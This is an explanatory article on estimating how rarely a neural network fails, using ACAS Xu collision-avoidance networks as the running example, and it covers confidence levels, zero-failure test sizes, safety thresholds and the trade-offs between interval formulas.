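# Confidence level, interval width and computing time when estimating how rarely a neural network fails

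## The failure rate, the interval around it and the settings an auditor controls

The failure rate of a neural network is the share of inputs on which its output breaks a stated requirement. For a network that steers an aircraft or a robot, this share ought to be very small, and small shares are hard to measure. Exact calculation takes too long for most networks, so an auditor usually runs the network on randomly chosen inputs, counts the failures and reports a range for the true rate. The auditor also reports a confidence level, such as 99%, and the computing time used. A narrower range or a higher confidence level takes more computing time, and how much more depends heavily on the method.

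### Property, distribution, rate

The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware, and explored neural networks as a smaller replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 such networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network runs.

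Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. These networks remain the most widely used version of the system in research, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). They are also small enough that slow exact methods sometimes finish on them, so researchers can check the results of fast methods against exact ones.

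A property consists of a region of inputs and a yes-or-no condition that the network's output must meet for each input in that region. Most published failure rates for ACAS Xu concern a property called φ2. It requires that, when the intruder is far away and much slower than the network's own aircraft, the network does not give clear of conflict the highest score, which would rank it as the worst choice. Katz and colleagues found inputs that break φ2 in 35 of the networks. They add that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A failure here is therefore a breach of φ2 as written, and not necessarily a dangerous manoeuvre.

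The failure rate p is the probability that an input x, drawn from a stated distribution D, breaks the property:

p = P(the network's output for x breaks the property), with x drawn from D.

Verification researchers call the failure rate, p, the violation rate. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a uniform distribution, so every input in the region counts equally and p is the number of inputs that break the property divided by the total number of inputs. Its worked example has two input variables, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. Of these, 8,951 break the property, so p is 87.7%.

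Real encounters, however, cluster in parts of the input region. If the failures sit in a corner that holds 2% of the region's volume and 20% of real encounters, the failure rate under a uniform distribution is a tenth of the rate in operation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which suits sensor noise. Their ACAS Xu figures are not directly comparable with the uniform ones, both because the distributions differ and because they count an output as unsafe when clear of conflict has the lowest score, whereas φ2 in its original form forbids it from having the highest. A failure rate is almost meaningless unless the property and distribution are stated with it.

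### Why a verifier's answer is not a rate

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in the region at once. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (one input that breaks the property) or no answer in the time allowed. The annual competition for these tools, which still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark, scores them on these outcomes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, minus 150 for a wrong result and none for a timeout.

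A proof that a property holds establishes a failure rate of zero, but a counterexample shows only that failures exist. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) calculated exact failure rates for property φ2, over uniformly distributed inputs, on three ACAS Xu networks that all have counterexamples. The rates were 1.43% for network 4.3, 0.15% for network 4.9 and 2.2% for network 5.8. A verifier returns the same result for all three, although network 5.8 fails almost fifteen times as often as network 4.9.

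Calculating the exact failure rate by trying every input is impractical. Five inputs with a thousand possible values each make 10^15 combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a million runs per second. Better exact methods split the input region into pieces and run a verifier on each, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. This avoids testing most inputs individually, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that these methods can still be slow.

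Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a network is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Marzari and colleagues introduced the problem of counting the inputs that break a property and proved that it is #P-complete. A fast method for this problem would therefore solve every problem in #P quickly, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

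The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds when at least one of three true-or-false statements is true. The network has one 0-or-1 input for every variable, and small groups of units compute "or", "not" and "and". The network breaks its property on exactly those inputs that make the whole formula true. A fast method for counting the failures would therefore also count the formula's solutions quickly, which is a standard #P-complete problem. Coarser questions are not much easier. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network outputs zero on more than half of a certain set of 2^n inputs is as hard as the corresponding majority question about formulas, even when the network's layers are only three units wide.

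*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) points out that these worst-case results do not determine which problems people can solve in practice. However, the measured running times are also long. The first exact counter of Marzari and colleagues took between 3 hours 16 minutes and 3 hours 54 minutes on toy networks with two inputs, and hit a 24-hour limit on every network with five inputs, including ACAS Xu. The three exact rates above came from a later version that runs on a graphics processor, and each took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes.

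### What the confidence level means

Sampling avoids the exact count. The auditor draws n inputs from D, where n is the sample budget, runs the network on each and finds k failures. The fraction k/n is an estimate of p, but it can mislead on its own. In their work on the faster counter, Marzari and colleagues describe a small three-input network on which a million random samples turned up no failures, although the exact rate was 0.00012%. At that rate a million samples contain 1.2 failures on average, and about three runs in ten contain none, so the result was unremarkable. Marzari and colleagues take it as a weakness of sampling, but the mistake would be to report 0% without a range.

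The range is a confidence interval, a lower and an upper bound that the auditor calculates from the sample by a fixed procedure. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the share of repeated audits in which the interval would contain the true failure rate, p, and δ is the allowed error probability. If δ = 0.01 and a hundred auditors each drew fresh inputs and followed the same procedure, they would get somewhat different intervals, and on average at least 99 would contain p.

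The confidence level describes the procedure that produces the interval, though people often read it as describing the network. For ACAS Xu network 2.7, Marzari and colleagues used CountingProVe, which counts failures in random parts of the input space, to obtain a 99% confidence interval of 2.35% to 5.22% for the failure rate on property φ2. The true rate is a fixed number that either lies in that interval or does not. The 99% is neither the probability that the network is safe nor the share of inputs on which it behaves well, which is between 94.78% and 97.65% if the interval is right. Strictly speaking, it is also not the probability that the true rate lies in the interval. That probability would depend on an assumption about which rates were plausible before the audit, and a confidence interval uses no such assumption.

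Coverage is how often the interval contains the true rate in practice. If every assumption behind an exact method holds, coverage is at least the stated confidence level. Approximate methods can fall below that level, while cautious ones exceed it but give wider intervals. Some methods have no δ. For example, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues produces bounds that are certain to hold, given the network and the input distribution.

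### One side or two, absolute or relative

Many audits need only one end of the interval. If p0 is the highest failure rate the audit will accept, the network passes when the upper bound is below p0 and fails when the lower bound is above p0. A single bound with its own confidence level is called a one-sided bound. A two-sided interval can support either verdict, but it supports neither when p0 lies inside it. With the interval above, network 2.7 fails at a threshold of 1% and passes at 10%, but the audit is undecided at 3%.

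One-sided bounds need fewer runs than two-sided intervals because they allocate all of δ to one kind of error. An auditor who combines a 99% lower bound with a 99% upper bound can guarantee only 98% confidence for the pair, since either bound might be wrong. An auditor can also skip the bounds, run n inputs and pass the network if at most c of them fail, where c is called the acceptance number. The strictest choice is c = 0, and the number of failure-free runs it requires depends on the threshold and the confidence level.

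Interval width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. An auditor can state it in percentage points or relative to the failure rate, and the choice matters a lot when failures are rare. The table compares the exact φ2 rates that Marzari and colleagues calculated on a graphics processor with the 99% intervals from CountingProVe for the same networks.

| Network | Exact rate | 99% interval | Absolute width | Width relative to the exact rate |
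|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 1.30% to 3.61% | 2.3 points | 1.6 times |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 2.5 points | 17 times |
| 5.8 | 2.20% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.7 points | 1.2 times |

All three intervals contain the exact rate and are about equally wide in absolute terms. An interval that wide is tolerable for network 5.8 but nearly useless for network 4.9, because an auditor with a threshold of 1% could not pass that network even though it fails only about once in 670 inputs.

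### What an audit costs, and what the auditor can set

A simple model covers the computing time T of nearly every method:

T = n × (time per run of the network) + m × (time per verifier call),

where m is the number of verifier calls. Plain sampling has m = 0. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor finishes in microseconds. Verifier calls are in another league. Marzari and colleagues timed single φ2 checks with α,β-CROWN, the tool that went on to win the 2026 competition. It needed about 8 seconds on each of three networks that have a counterexample, and 74 and 85 seconds on two for which it proved that there is none. If a run takes 10 microseconds, one 8-second call costs as much as 800,000 samples.

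The first term is easy to predict, since the auditor can time one run and multiply by the number of runs. If a large network takes one second per run, a million samples take 11.6 days on one machine. Using more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time. The second term is much harder to predict, given a tenfold spread on a single property.

An auditor controls three settings: the confidence level, the sample budget and the tolerance parameter. The tolerance parameter sets how much imprecision a method may leave, and it needs care because its meaning differs between methods and occasionally within one. The algorithm of Li and colleagues divides the input space into boxes that are entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided, and stops at a tolerance ε. In their description of the algorithm, ε limits the total probability of the undecided boxes, and hence the width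 of the final interval, but in their experiments it limits only the largest undecided box. With ε at 0.00001, their intervals for retrained copies of nine ACAS Xu networks were between 1.35 and 7.75 percentage points wide, more than a thousand times ε.

For a given method and a given true rate, fixing two of confidence, width and time determines the third, at least on average. In the work of Boetius and colleagues, the bounds are certain, so only width and time can vary. On network 4.3 their interval for φ2 ran from 0.17% to 2.92% after 10 seconds, from 0.61% to 2.26% after a minute and from 1.12% to 1.75% after an hour. So 360 times the computing time made the interval a little over four times narrower. On network 4.9, where failures are rarer, the same increase made it nearly sixteen times narrower. How much extra time narrows the interval depends on the network and on the true rate p.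 The auditor does not know p beforehand, so any audit plan has to start from a guess at it or from the worst case.

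## Choosing the threshold, the confidence level and the chance of passing

The simplest audit plan, with an acceptance number of zero, determines the sample budget n from only the threshold p0 and the allowed error probability δ, so it requires no guess at the true failure rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a network fails on exactly a share p0 of inputs. One random input is safe with probability 1 − p0, so n independent inputs are all safe with probability (1 − p0)^n. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) works through a small case: a bug that appears in 10% of runs stays hidden for five runs with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. A network worse than p0 is even less likely to produce a clean sample, so the chance of wrongly passing a bad network is at most δ whenever

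(1 − p0)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives the sample budget:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p0)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p0.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p0) is almost equal to p0 when p0 is small. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is very nearly 3, so n is about 3/p0. Equivalently, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 people would. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

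| Confidence level | Clean runs for p0 = 0.01 | Clean runs for p0 = 0.001 | Clean runs for p0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 99% | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| 99.9% | 688 | 6,905 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% makes a wrong pass fifty times less likely and takes only 2.3 times as many runs, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Making the threshold ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. An auditor with 46,050 clean runs could claim a failure rate below 0.0001 at 99% confidence, or a rate below 0.001 with an error probability of about 10^-20. The extra confidence in the second claim has no practical value, because a bug in the test program is far more likely. Once δ is down to 1% or 0.1%, extra runs are usually better used to lower the threshold.

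Conventional settings do not transfer between problems. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001 to certify which parts of a network belong to the mechanism behind a given behaviour, and they describe these values as standard practice. For a failure rate, 1,000 runs without a failure at the same error probability give an upper bound of 0.69%, which is too high for an auditor with a threshold of 0.1%. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, which concerns AI systems that approve changes to computer infrastructure, He and Yu (2026) similarly warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one failure in a million. They advise evaluators to report the weakest bound that the sample supports or to admit that the sample is too small. By the rule of three, 300 examples without a failure support a claim that the failure rate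 is at most 1%, and a claim of one in a million needs about 3 million.

### A strict test also fails good networks

The rule limits the chance of passing a network that fails too often, but not the chance of rejecting a good one. ACAS Xu network 4.9, whose exact failure rate on property φ2 is 0.15%, would pass the 2,995-run test for p0 = 0.001 about 1% of the time, which is acceptable. But a network with a true failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold, would also be rejected fairly often. Its chance of producing no failures is 0.9999^2995, or about 74%, so the auditor would reject it in about one audit out of four.

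For any zero-failure test, a network with failure rate p passes with probability roughly δ^(p/p0). A network at a tenth of the threshold p0 passes a 95% test 74% of the time, a 99% test 63% of the time and a 99.9% test 50% of the time. At half the threshold, it passes the 95% test only 22% of the time. Higher confidence therefore requires more runs and also makes a developer's network more likely to fail the test when its failure rate is below the threshold. A failed test doesn't show that the rate exceeds p0, since one failure in 2,995 runs gives an estimated rate of about 0.03%.

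The remedy is to run more inputs and tolerate a few failures. The probability of at most c failures in n runs is

P(pass) = Σ (n choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, c.

The auditor sets p = p0 and finds the smallest n for which the sum is at most δ. Putting a lower failure rate into the same formula then gives a good network's chance of passing. The table shows the results for p0 = 0.001 at 95% confidence, with slightly rounded sample sizes.

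| Acceptance number c | Sample budget n | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.0001 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,296 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,513 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 17 | 25,500 | almost 100% | 90% |

All five plans are equally likely to reject a network whose failure rate is at the threshold. For a network ten times better than required, allowing one failure removes most of the risk of wrongly rejecting it, but takes 58% more runs. A network only twice as good as required needs 17 allowed failures and more than eight times the original number of runs to have a 90% chance of passing. The number of runs needed depends mainly on the gap between the network's likely failure rate and the threshold. If that gap is narrow, improving the network may take fewer resources than enlarging the audit.

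To choose c, the auditor therefore needs an estimate of the true failure rate and a target for the chance of passing, say 90%. The estimate should preferably come from development tests on inputs that the audit will not reuse. The auditor raises c from zero, recalculating n each time, until the chance of passing given by the formula reaches the target. A bad estimate doesn't affect the confidence level and only makes the audit larger than necessary or more likely to reject a good network.

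The auditor has to fix c and n before the first run. Suppose the auditor plans for zero failures in 2,995 runs, sees one, and extends the sample to 4,744 runs because that size allows one failure. A network exactly at the threshold now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. There are valid designs for extending a sample or stopping early, but their limits account for this extra chance from the start.

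Reliability engineers call the probability of passing a bad system consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one producer's risk. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that a test designed to limit only one of these risks can leave the other high. With producer's risk fixed at 5%, a system ten times less reliable than required would pass more than half the time if the test ended at the first failure, but only about 2% of the time if it ended at the third.

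### Where a threshold comes from

A failure rate matters because of the harm that the failures cause, so the threshold should follow from the amount of harm that people will tolerate. If N is the number of inputs the network will face in service and h is the probability that a failure leads to an accident, then

p0 = (tolerable expected number of accidents) / (N × h).

Suppose a fleet of drones will face 10 million encounters, with one input per encounter. Suppose also that one failure in 100 ends in a collision and that the regulator tolerates 0.1 expected collisions. The threshold is then 0.1 / (10,000,000 × 0.01), or one in a million. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence needs about 3 million runs. These take 30 seconds of computing at 10 microseconds per run, or 35 days at one second per run.

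Aviation's best-known target, fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation in civil transport aircraft, comes from similar arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite it in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, that rate gives a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. That probability implies about 100 million flying hours in total, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many safety-critical systems. They also note that it excluded software faults. The guidance then used to certify airborne software set no numerical target, on the grounds that no available method could estimate such rates with enough confidence.

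Other industries set their targets in different units. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The strictest corresponds to between 10^-9 and 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour for systems in continuous use, and to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 failures per demand for systems that act only in an emergency. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This limit on what assessors may claim pushes designers to add separate safety mechanisms instead of relying on a lower figure. In cars, ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability (whether the people involved can still avoid harm). The resulting level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system, so an auditor who wants a failure rate has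 to derive one separately.

A third approach is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the American road fatality rate of 2013, about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatality, which matches the zero-failure rule.

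The unit of the threshold has to match the unit of the sample. Butler and Finelli convert a mission target into a rate per input with

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K × t),

where P is the allowed probability of failure per mission, K the number of inputs per unit of time and t the length of the mission. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight needs a failure rate below 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. An auditor who used 10^-9 as the threshold per input would be too lenient by a factor of 360,000.

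Different kinds of failure may also need different thresholds. A safety monitor in a car can brake for no reason, or it can fail to brake when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records showing that a failure occurred, but not which kind, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In a neural network audit, counting each kind separately takes almost no extra work, because the auditor has every output.

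### Can testing reach one in a billion?

Butler and Finelli's classic analysis concluded that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. They considered a system allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Using published data for six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

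Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about the failure rate as a prior belief and updates that belief as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the rate, the probability that the next t hours will pass without failure, after t0 hours without one, is t0 / (t0 + t). A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

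Engineers often hope to get round this by combining several systems and multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the systems fail independently. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point to an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also make separately trained networks fail together.

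The classic argument depends on how long it takes to test one input. Butler and Finelli give the expected wait until a failure as R × K × t / P, where R is that time. In their main example R is a tenth of a second, the same as in flight. If a neural network in a simulator reduces R to 10 microseconds, the wait falls from 1.14 million years to 114. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes three times as long, about 342 years on one processor core or less than two weeks on 10,000 cores. Butler and Finelli considered accelerated testing but thought it unrealistic for real-time systems, partly because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. For a property such as φ2, however, the check only compares five numbers. So for a small network with a simple property, computing time alone no longer rules out testing for even these failure rates.

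The remaining obstacle is the input distribution. A claim of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input depends on the auditor's knowledge of situations that occur once in 10^15 inputs, and nobody has that knowledge for air traffic. If the distribution omits a type of encounter that makes up one input in a trillion, and the network fails on all of them, the true rate is 360 times the target and no number of simulated runs will reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a related point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looked back at their argument after 20 years. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, they wrote, so confidence was now more likely to be limited by doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each output. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, that others had read into their earlier paper. The failure rate an assessor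 can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object that an assessor rarely starts with no evidence. Standard Bayesian methods can use such evidence, but they require a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates, and few people can justify one. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced an alternative now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

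In the version of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the threshold p0. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p0. After n clean runs the probability that the rate is below p0 is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n],

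and setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

n ≈ ln[(1 − δ)(1 − θ) / (δθ)] / (p0 − ε).

For the self-driving car, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers, 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal cuts the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% raises it to 476 million. For a threshold of 0.001 and a goal of 0.0001, the formula gives about 830 clean runs at a prior confidence of θ = 0.9 and about 5,700 at θ = 0.1, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary zero-failure test. The prior reduces the number of runs here only if θ is above about 0.56. At θ = 0.95 no runs are needed, because the prior confidence already meets the required level.

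Unlike an ordinary confidence level, the resulting 95% is a probability that the failure rate is below the threshold, given the prior.

The saving comes with conditions:

- The evidence for θ has to be independent of the test and has to be real. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A good track record is weaker than it looks: by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes out of ten with the same development method justify a probability of 11/12 for the next product, but somebody must first have shown that all ten met the goal.
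- Clean runs can never support a claim stricter than the goal ε, however many there are.
- The network under test has to be the one that goes into service, a condition that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also makes explicit. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 69 million clean miles with an old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse still needs about 19 million more. An assessor who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed in the first place.
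- Failures are expensive. To support a claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles after one fatality, the method requires 3.88 billion miles even at θ = 0.9, against 1.15 billion for a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely.
- The runs have to be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if an assessor starts with too little confidence and suspects that failures cluster, a long clean record eventually lowers confidence in the system. Inputs drawn separately at random avoid this problem, but consecutive miles on a road or moments in a flight log do not.

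Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that gives a conservative estimate of the failure rate may give an optimistic estimate of the chance of a thousand future failure-free runs, so an assessor cannot simply reuse it for the second question.

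For most neural network audits, the method probably saves too little time to justify the objections it is likely to raise. Avoiding 2,000 runs of an ACAS Xu network saves about a fiftieth of a second. The method is much easier to justify when each run is a crash test, a mile of driving or an hour of expert judgement.

### Confidence across a whole audit

Auditing ten properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks takes 450 tests. If every network-property pair had a failure rate at the threshold, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly passing such a pair, about 22 would pass by luck. The auditor could have 95% confidence in any one verdict chosen in advance, but not in the claim that all the passes are correct.

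The standard correction divides the allowed error among the tests. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so with 450 tests and 95% joint confidence each test gets

δ = 0.05 / 450 ≈ 0.00011.

This holds even if the tests share inputs or the networks tend to fail together. For p0 = 0.001, the zero-failure rule now requires 9,101 clean runs per pair instead of 2,995. Making each test 450 times stricter only triples the number of runs because that number grows logarithmically with strictness.

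The effect on the chance of passing is larger. A network with a true rate of 0.0001 gets through 9,101 runs without failure only 40% of the time. In a single test, allowing one failure gave it a 92% chance of passing. To restore that chance, the auditor has to allow three failures in about 15,800 runs. Even then, about 34 of 450 equally good pairs would fail by chance. Allowing eleven failures in about 29,100 runs per pair gives at least a 97% chance that all 450 pairs pass. That takes 13.1 million runs in total, which last just over two minutes at 10 microseconds per run or five months at one second per run.

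Joint confidence is appropriate when one wrong pass would make the overall conclusion wrong, as with a certificate stating that every network meets every property. It is also appropriate when someone will select results after seeing them, for example by deploying whichever of 20 candidate networks passed, and when a network can be submitted repeatedly. If each audit uses a 95% confidence level, a developer who retrains and resubmits a network after each failure has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if every version's failure rate is exactly at the threshold.

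If each verdict leads to its own decision and a mistake affects only that decision, the ordinary confidence level for each test is enough. The auditor should then state that some of the passes may be wrong. If the main concern is how often the complete system fails in service, 450 separate tests are the wrong design. The auditor can instead draw whole situations from the operating distribution, run the network that the system would use in each one, and count a failure whenever any applicable property is violated. This is a single test with a single δ, so 2,995 runs without a failure are again enough for a threshold of 0.001. However, the test could miss a high failure rate in a network that the system rarely uses.

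## Interval width from a fixed number of direct samples

A pass-or-fail test shows whether a network's failure rate is below a threshold, but developers and regulators often want to know the rate itself. If the auditor fixes the number of runs n in advance and then counts k failures, several standard formulas give a confidence interval from n and k. All of them assume that the runs are independent and have the same failure rate p. The choice of formula matters because, on the same data, one valid interval can be seven times as wide as another.

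### Five formulas

In what follows p̂ = k/n is the observed failure rate. The normal interval, also known as the Wald interval, is the one in most textbooks:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

z depends only on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99% and 3.29 for 99.9%. The formula relies on the average of many independent results being roughly normally distributed. This approximation is poor when there are few failures and useless when there are none. With k = 0, the interval runs from zero to zero, so 50 runs without a failure would wrongly imply, at any confidence level, that the network never fails.

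The Wilson interval uses the same approximation, but calculates the spread from the unknown true rate p instead of the observed one. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

This interval never extends below zero and has a sensible width even when the sample contains no failures. As with the normal interval, its coverage may fall below the stated confidence level.

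The exact interval, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, does have that guarantee. It uses the binomial formula directly. The upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ/2, and the lower bound is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability:

- upper bound: the p that solves Σ (n choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ/2, summed over i = 0, …, k
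- lower bound: the p that solves the same equation, summed over i = k, …, n (or zero if k = 0).

Statistics packages solve both equations instantly, using quantiles of the beta distribution. The interval is called "exact" because its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every n and p. The actual coverage is usually a little higher, because k can only be a whole number and the bounds therefore move in steps. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact interval to certify control policies. To keep the trials independent, it counts each simulated episode as one trial and resets the simulator to a fresh random state before the next.

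Hoeffding's interval is also valid for every n and p:

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The width of a Hoeffding interval does not depend on the number of failures, so the auditor knows it before the first run. However, the interval is far too wide for rare failures. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the one-sided version gives a 95% upper bound of 2.2%, while the zero-failure rule gives 0.1%.

The last formula comes from Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification and confidence intervals for naive rare-event estimators*. They derived it from Chernoff's inequality, which limits how far a count is likely to stray from its average. With L = ln(2/δ), the bounds are

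- upper bound: p̂ + L/n + √(L²/n² + 2p̂L/n)
- lower bound: p̂ + L/(2n) − √(L²/(4n²) + 2p̂L/n).

This interval is also valid, and it narrows when failures are rare. Bai and Lam wanted a formula simple enough to analyse by hand. They advise against using it in real audits because the exact interval is narrower.

The table gives 95% intervals for two small counts, in failures per 100,000 inputs, with negative lower bounds replaced by zero.

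| Interval | Guaranteed coverage | 0 failures in 100,000 runs | 10 failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0 to 0 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| Wilson | No | 0 to 3.8 | 5.4 to 18.4 |
| Exact | Yes | 0 to 3.7 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| Chernoff | Yes | 0 to 7.4 | 3.1 to 23.0 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 0 to 429 | 0 to 439 |

With no failures, the exact upper bound is 3.7 per 100,000, compared with 3 from the rule of three. The exact bound is higher because the two-sided interval is calculated with half of δ assigned to the lower bound, even though a lower bound of zero cannot be wrong.

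### The cost of a narrower interval and of more confidence

The normal formula is good enough for planning. If w is the half-width the auditor wants, setting w = z × √(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives

n = z² × p(1 − p) / w².

Since w is squared, halving the width takes four times as many runs, and an interval a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many. The confidence level affects the number of runs only through z². Going from 95% to 99.9% raises z² from 3.84 to 10.83, so keeping the same width takes about 2.8 times as many runs.

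| Confidence level | z | Width for the same n, relative to 95% | Runs for the same width, relative to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 1.68 | 2.8 |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 1.99 | 3.9 |

An auditor with four times as many samples can therefore halve the interval's width or keep the width and cut the error probability from one in 20 to one in 10,000. As with the zero-failure rule, reducing the error probability by a given factor takes fewer extra samples than narrowing the interval by the same factor.

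### Why Hoeffding's interval is so wide

Suppose 7,500 of 1,000,000 runs fail, an observed rate of 0.75%, and the auditor wants 99.9% confidence. The exact interval is 0.722% to 0.779%, or about ±0.028 percentage points. The normal and Wilson intervals differ from it by less than 0.001 points. The Chernoff interval is about ±0.034 points. The Hoeffding interval is ±0.195 points, from 0.555% to 0.945%, almost seven times as wide as the exact interval.

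Hoeffding's interval is wider than the exact one mainly because its formula doesn't use the observed failure rate. If a run counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, the standard deviation of the result is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate. This is 0.086 at a failure rate of 0.75%, but Hoeffding's formula has to hold for every p, so it in effect uses the maximum, 0.5, which is 5.8 times too large. The remaining factor of about 1.2 arises because the formula has √(2 ln(2/δ)) = 3.90 where the normal formula has z = 3.29. Hoeffding's method would need about 47 million runs instead of one million to match the width of the exact interval.

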